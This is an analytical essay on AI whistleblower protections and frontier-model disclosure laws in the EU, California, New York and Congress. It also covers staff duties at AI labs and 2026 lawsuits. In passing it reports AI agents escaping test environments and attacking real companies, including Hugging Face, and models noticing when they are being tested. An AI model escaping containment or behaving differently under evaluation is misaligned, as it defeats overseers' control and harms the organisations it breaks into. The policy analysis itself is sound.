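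The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and former employees, and it also protects relatives at risk of retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A person may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. But the directive protects reports of breaches of law, and a model can be dangerous even if its maker has broken no law. It also works through the national laws of EU members, so an engineer employed in San Francisco will usually find it hard to use.

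No US federal statute specifically covers AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that the bill would let workers report a security hole or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double the lost pay. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

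### Two open letters

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that they accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. California's SB 53 later gave some employees part of the anonymous reporting system the signers had requested. The state still leaves companies to decide whether to protect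 staff who go public after other routes fail.

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by Mowshowitz, estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening.

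The letter warned that AI might soon develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It described no test or incident, so it showed what the signers feared but gave the public no new facts about any model. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI complained that it was too soft even as a statement of fear. He argued that engineers who thought a bridge might collapse would not begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because it let people with different views sign. Both have a point, since milder wording attracts more signatures but reveals less about what each signer believes.

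Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it was safer than most kinds of dissent. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day.

### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks told the public

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right that the staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted his own summary and said he was speaking for himself.

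Newspapers quoted their statements side by side, but the statements differ greatly as evidence.

| | Reported from inside the industry | Judged or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Senior people express more fear in private than in the press; models notice when someone is testing them | Both companies are gambling with people's lives; AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| Hubinger | Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence | The chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is over 10% |
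| Marks | More senior staff tend to be more worried; existing methods can only nudge models toward better behavior | Extinction, or something as bad, could come in the next few years |

Coxon described private conversations that an outsider couldn't learn about from a system card. His account is direct evidence of what people at these companies believe, but only indirect evidence of the danger, since they could all be mistaken. He did not allege that either company had hidden a particular test result. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

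Hubinger's most useful statement was about the plan, because he leads the relevant work and would probably know if a convincing one existed. His figure of 10% attracted more attention, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, rightly treats it as a personal estimate. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, adds that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it, though a short post on X has little room for either.

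Marks also mentioned that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. This was the most concrete evidence in any of the posts, but the incidents were already public. Marks added the perspective of someone whose job is to try to prevent such behavior.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, argues that the replies turned one man's resignation into a disclosure. That is true of the beliefs, which several current employees confirmed under their own names. Amodei himself said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. A bank's security staff would still have learned nothing about which of their systems a model could enter. The people better placed to use the posts were legislators, who could ask both companies to publish whatever plans they had.

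Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but SB 53 would not have protected his posts because he addressed them to the public, and he may not have been a covered employee anyway. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so his warning cost him money. That sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It also makes it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting the company's shares, although he kept his equity in OpenAI.

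### Whether to work at a training firm

Coxon also gave up the chance to see the next model when he resigned. He can still explain what he saw up to September, but unlike Marks, he can't update that account. Marks writes that he stays because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction.

People who defend taking these jobs say that much of the best safety research needs access to the strongest models, along with computing power and colleagues that few outsiders have. They also think a careful company can influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year. When something goes badly wrong, it also helps if some employees want to report it.

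Critics reply that most jobs at a training firm make its models stronger, whatever the employee intends. Even safety work can do this, as Christiano's critics said of RLHF. Critics expect new hires to have little influence, and think some will come to share the company's outlook because their friends and savings are there. They are also skeptical of whistleblowing, because junior staff may never see the crucial evidence and a firm can keep someone who has spoken out once away from sensitive work. An employee who expects only one chance to speak out may therefore wait too long for perfect proof.

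Much of this disagreement is about what the firm would do without the safety work. Suppose a researcher cuts the chance that a model causes a disaster from 2% to 1.9%, and the firm trains two such models. If it would have trained both anyway, she has lowered the total risk from about 4% to 3.8%. If it would have stopped at one without the reassurance of her work, she has helped to raise the total risk from 2% to 3.8%. She might learn which case she is in by asking whether her team's results have ever delayed a release.

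The excuse that somebody else would take the job is no better for an engineer than for a cloud host, and may be weaker, since the firm presumably hired her because it thought she was better than the next candidate. Coxon urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. But rejecting that excuse doesn't mean everyone should quit, because if only the worried people leave, the firm keeps the staff least likely to report a problem. A pretraining researcher who thinks the whole project is reckless has a strong reason to leave, because her work directly advances it. A safety researcher with the same opinion has a better reason to stay, if she can still publish her findings or take them to someone with power over the firm.

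### What safety staff owe

If duties followed causal contribution alone, safety researchers would owe less disclosure than almost any other technical staff. They know the most about the danger, and most of them try to reduce it. It seems perverse to give them the heaviest duty to speak, especially if doing so discourages people from taking the job or encourages firms to tell them less.

A lifeguard has to warn swimmers even though he didn't make the sea dangerous, because watching the water is his job and because parents on the beach watch less closely once he is there. Section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts contains a similar rule. Someone who takes on a task that he should recognize as necessary to protect others can be liable if he does it carelessly and they are hurt because somebody relied on him. Firms that train AI models publish their safety teams' results partly to reassure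 the public, so a bank that reads a system card is relying on the people who ran the tests.

Safety staff owe more disclosure than their part in making the hazard would suggest, even though they deserve less blame for it. Some also contribute more to the danger than their job title implies, for example by training a model to attack networks so they can measure how good it might become at it. They should treat that version of the model as a hazard they helped to create.

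How much a safety researcher must disclose depends on what the firm has already published. If the system card reports her results fairly, she doesn't have to tell the public anything more about them. If it leaves out the test in which the model broke into a copy of a bank's network, she should object before the release, then go to the board, and then to a regulator. The same applies to a pretraining researcher who happens to see the result. Otherwise, a firm could escape the duty by keeping its safety team uninformed. Firms could make objecting easier by letting the people who ran the tests publish a dissent in the system card, as judges do when they disagree with the majority.

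## Whom disclosure laws treat as the developer

Until recently, a training firm could decide whether to publish a system card. California now requires large firms to publish much of what goes into one, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Each of these laws puts the main duty on a single party, so lawmakers had to define that party in a way that separates it from everyone else who helped make the model.

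### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to a "frontier developer", which the text archived by AGORA defines as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has additional obligations.

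Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. A small firm's report needs little more than the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the firm. A large firm must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Normally every three months, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

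The larger duties depend on revenue, so a firm that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a model as dangerous as Mythos without publishing any risk assessment.

A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the firm must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model breaking out of a test and copying a bank's files would usually count only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, so the public doesn't see them. From January 2027 the office will produce an anonymized annual summary. A bank's security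 staff will therefore learn most from the transparency report.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The original covered firms that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amendment adopted California's definitions, including the revenue test. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

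The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, differs from California's law on incident reporting and penalties. A firm must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. An email from a cloud host could therefore start the 72 hours, even though the host has no duty to send it. A large firm that fails to publish or report what the act requires can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

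New York also requires these firms to disclose their owners, who have nothing to file themselves. A privately held firm must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least 50%. Google and Amazon each owned more than 13% of Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Anthropic would have had to list both if it had stayed private, but as a public company it need not list either.

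The Act leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. The developer could blame a data contractor in court, even though the Act would not have required the contractor to disclose anything beforehand.

### Why the threshold leaves out suppliers

These laws use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to determine which models they cover, and they require whoever "trained" a covered model to report on it. Suppose a firm rents machines from a host for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The host's chips carry out all the operations, but the firm wrote the code, started the run and kept the result, so in ordinary English the firm trained the model. Under both laws, coverage also depends on how much computing power a person "used" to train the model, and the host only supplied power for somebody else to use. The company that made the chips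 was even less directly involved in the training.

This choice is also practical, because only the firm can be sure of the total number of operations. If it divides the run equally among four hosts, each host sees 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, even though the total is three times the threshold.

Investors fall outside the definition for much the same reason. Someone who bought shares in the company did not "initiate" a model's training, though an investor who ordered that particular model might have. An affiliate's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, but affiliates are companies under common control, so Amazon's nonvoting stake doesn't make it an affiliate of Anthropic.

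Joint projects are harder to classify. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to one model, each could argue in California that it used too little computing power to count as the developer. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group "acting in concert", which makes that argument much weaker. That definition is probably also the closest either law comes to covering a supplier, since a host that planned a training run with its customer might belong to such a group.

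Training computation is easy to measure, but Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that it is often a poor proxy for the harms a model could do in different uses. They would rather lawmakers regulate particular uses and the whole "risk chain" behind each. That makes sense for a hiring tool, whose dangers depend on how an employer uses it. But a model that can break into networks has that ability before anyone decides what to use it for, so somebody has to test for it then.

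### The European definition

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on a "provider", which for general-purpose models is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. A company that hired a contractor to train a model and then sold it as its own would be the provider. A firm that trained a model but did not release it generally would not be, although the American laws would already treat it as a frontier developer.

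The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, as Wang and colleagues explain, but the European Commission uses training computation as a guide. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

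Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider of a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

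These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must disclose** | Whoever trained the model or began to | The same | Whoever developed it, or had it developed, and put it on the market |
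| **Computing threshold** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>23</sup> as a guide; 10<sup>25</sup> for systemic risk |
| **What the public gets** | A transparency report; from large firms, risk summaries and a framework | The same | A summary of the training data |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |
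| **In effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

European regulators can obtain a great deal of information under these rules, but most of it is never made public. A bank that builds software on a model is entitled to some documentation, but a bank that fears an attack by someone else's model gets only the summary of training data, which doesn't show whether the model can break into its network.

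### What suppliers owe in Europe

Unlike the two American laws, the AI Act requires some suppliers to share information, but only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 25, a company that supplies tools, services or components for such a system must make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

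Suppose a company builds software that decides whether people can borrow money, using repayment records from a data supplier. The company has to check the records for bias, which it can't do properly without knowing how the supplier chose them. Article 25 of the EU AI Act gives it legal grounds to insist that the supplier explain. The supplier can still protect its trade secrets, and it has to explain its choices only to the company, which might never pass the explanation on to borrowers.

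A frontier model is not a high-risk system just because it is powerful. The contractor who sells exercises in breaking into software therefore has no duty to Anthropic under Article 25, while someone who supplies data for a small lender's scoring tool has to cooperate. This is odd if the aim is to find out about the worst dangers. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

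Article 25 exempts people who publish free, open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models. So a volunteer who maintains an open-source testing program doesn't have to sign an agreement with every company that downloads it.

A separate exemption covers providers that release a model's weights under a free and open license, along with information about its design and use. They need not prepare the documentation for regulators and downstream companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Under the guidelines, a provider loses the exemption by charging for the model. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. A frontier model is well above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so releasing it openly doesn't reduce its provider's obligations.

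California and New York reach the same result without an exemption. Under both laws, a firm "deploys" a model when it makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes publishing the weights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone who modifies a model might also have something to disclose, but the Commission didn't want to treat every hospital that fine-tunes a model as its maker. Its guidelines therefore treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into training the original.

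Someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a third of the original. A modification that uses 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations (40%) therefore makes its maker a provider, while one that uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (20%) does not. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document what it changed, including any new training data, but doesn't have to repeat the original firm's work. Because the original model in this example was above the systemic-risk threshold, the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

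The modifier may not know how much computation the original took, since many firms keep this secret. If it can't estimate the figure, and the original poses systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The smaller modification would then be about 18 times the threshold. A firm that keeps its training computation secret can therefore cause customers who modify its model to be treated as providers.

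California's law gives the same answers in this example, but for a different reason. The modified model is a frontier model in both cases, because the original run counts toward its total. But the modifier seems to become a frontier developer only if it has used enough computing power itself, and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations is above the threshold while 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> is not. If the original had taken 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the larger modification would still exceed California's fixed threshold but would fall well below Europe's, which would have risen to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

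The one-third threshold is a sensible test of who did much of the training, but a bad test of who added a danger. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens of text when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their small models. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on that much text would take about 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than a millionth of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Somebody could remove a model's safeguards with even less computation and publish the result, and under the guideline they would not have to disclose anything, despite having created the danger that the new version adds.

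Each of several modifiers can also stay below the threshold even if their combined changes exceed it. If one company adds 20% to the original model's training compute and a second adds the same amount of compute to the result, the second starts from a model of 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so its share is about 17%. Neither becomes a provider, although together they add 40% to the original compute.

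### Bills in Congress

None of the main frontier AI bills that emerged in Congress in 2026 puts a disclosure duty on chip makers, cloud providers, investors or data suppliers as such.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, along with a three-year limit on state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on it after the House referred it to two committees on July 23. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

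The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier developer much as California does. It adds duties in tiers based on a firm's size over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
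| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The top tier would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis. Its writer had complained that the June draft used only revenue to decide which companies it covered, so a rich company with nothing to sell could train frontier models and have no duties. The new bottom tier has no revenue minimum, so the basic duties would apply to such a company.

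A firm's payments to a cloud host for training count toward the firm's spending on AI development. They can therefore push the firm into a higher tier, but they create no duty for the host.

The outside organizations are the only new party with something to report. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that they could see a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. They would see much more than a cloud host would, but nothing in the summary would let them demand the host's records.

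The bill would also treat any loss of control as an incident, whether or not anybody was hurt. For a bank, this change may matter more than requiring another party to report.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risks. It targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois. Because the summary mentions only obligations on developers, a state could perhaps still require cloud providers to report, though the providers would surely challenge this in court.

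Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a bill senators were drafting in September would override state AI laws, give AI firms a duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. A duty on "AI firms" could cover more companies than a duty on whoever trained a model, depending on how the final bill defines the term.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would create a reporting duty for suppliers. Companies that export advanced AI chips would have to tell the Commerce Department if they receive credible information that someone has diverted the chips. Sellers can plausibly find out where their chips went, and they would not have to know what anyone trained on them.

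### Whom the November lawsuits name

Lawsuits filed in November 2026 identify developers in much the same way. On November 12, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint from Platkin LLP names Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities, and calls them all "Frontier AI Companies".

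The complaint doesn't name Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, Oracle or any data supplier. It also omits Amazon, even though Amazon trains its own models. It quotes alarming statements by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk but names none of them as defendants.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so they have to show that each defendant did something unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. This is much easier to argue about a company that trains a model after warning that it could kill people than about one that manufactures chips. If the groups had wanted only to stop frontier AI, they would have had reason, based on the measures of causation, to target suppliers that nobody can replace, such as TSMC.

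Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified "Does". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that its agents had got out. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which can apply to businesses of any kind. So a supplier that no AI law covers could still face such a suit over its own conduct, though Bonta did not name a supplier in this one.

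The case also shows how much a single discloser can leave out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta says the company still refuses to give details of all of them. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents if nobody was hurt, so its silence may have been lawful under that statute even if a court finds its public assurances misleading.

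### One discloser or several

The best argument for having one discloser is that everyone knows whom to hold to account. In September, the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, noticed that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's view that this may have broken the law. The Midas Project didn't need inside information, because OpenAI's promise was public and anyone could check whether the assessments had appeared. If OpenAI, its hosts and its data suppliers had shared the duty, each could have said that the missing assessments were another's job.

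Having one discloser also avoids many useless reports. Hundreds of companies supply data for AI, and most of them know nothing about its dangers that their customers don't. If each had to file a report on every model, a regulator would have trouble finding the few reports that mattered.

One argument against relying on a single discloser is that it may not be the first to know of an incident. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face had noticed the attack because it was the victim. A host or software supplier might notice the next escape before there is a victim, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require it to tell anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public, so a host could send one, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. The danger posed by a model that hasn't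 yet hurt anyone may also not qualify as an incident.

The training firm lacks access to some facts, such as a contractor's knowledge that rival firms are buying the same hacking exercises. A firm that keeps training after announcing a pause is also unlikely to report itself. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can enforce that rule only if somebody with contrary evidence comes forward. The law protects some of the firm's employees who do so, but gives no comparable protection to staff at the company hosting the training.

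These facts don't justify making suppliers publish their own risk reports. Lawmakers could instead extend the idea behind Article 25 from loan software to frontier models, so that a host or data contractor would have to answer a training firm's safety questions. They could also require the supplier to tell a regulator if its records contradicted the firm's public statements.

New York may not need a new law to start asking developers about their suppliers. Its regulator can consider additional reporting requirements under the RAISE Act, and it could ask each large developer which safety questions it put to its suppliers and which suppliers refused to answer.
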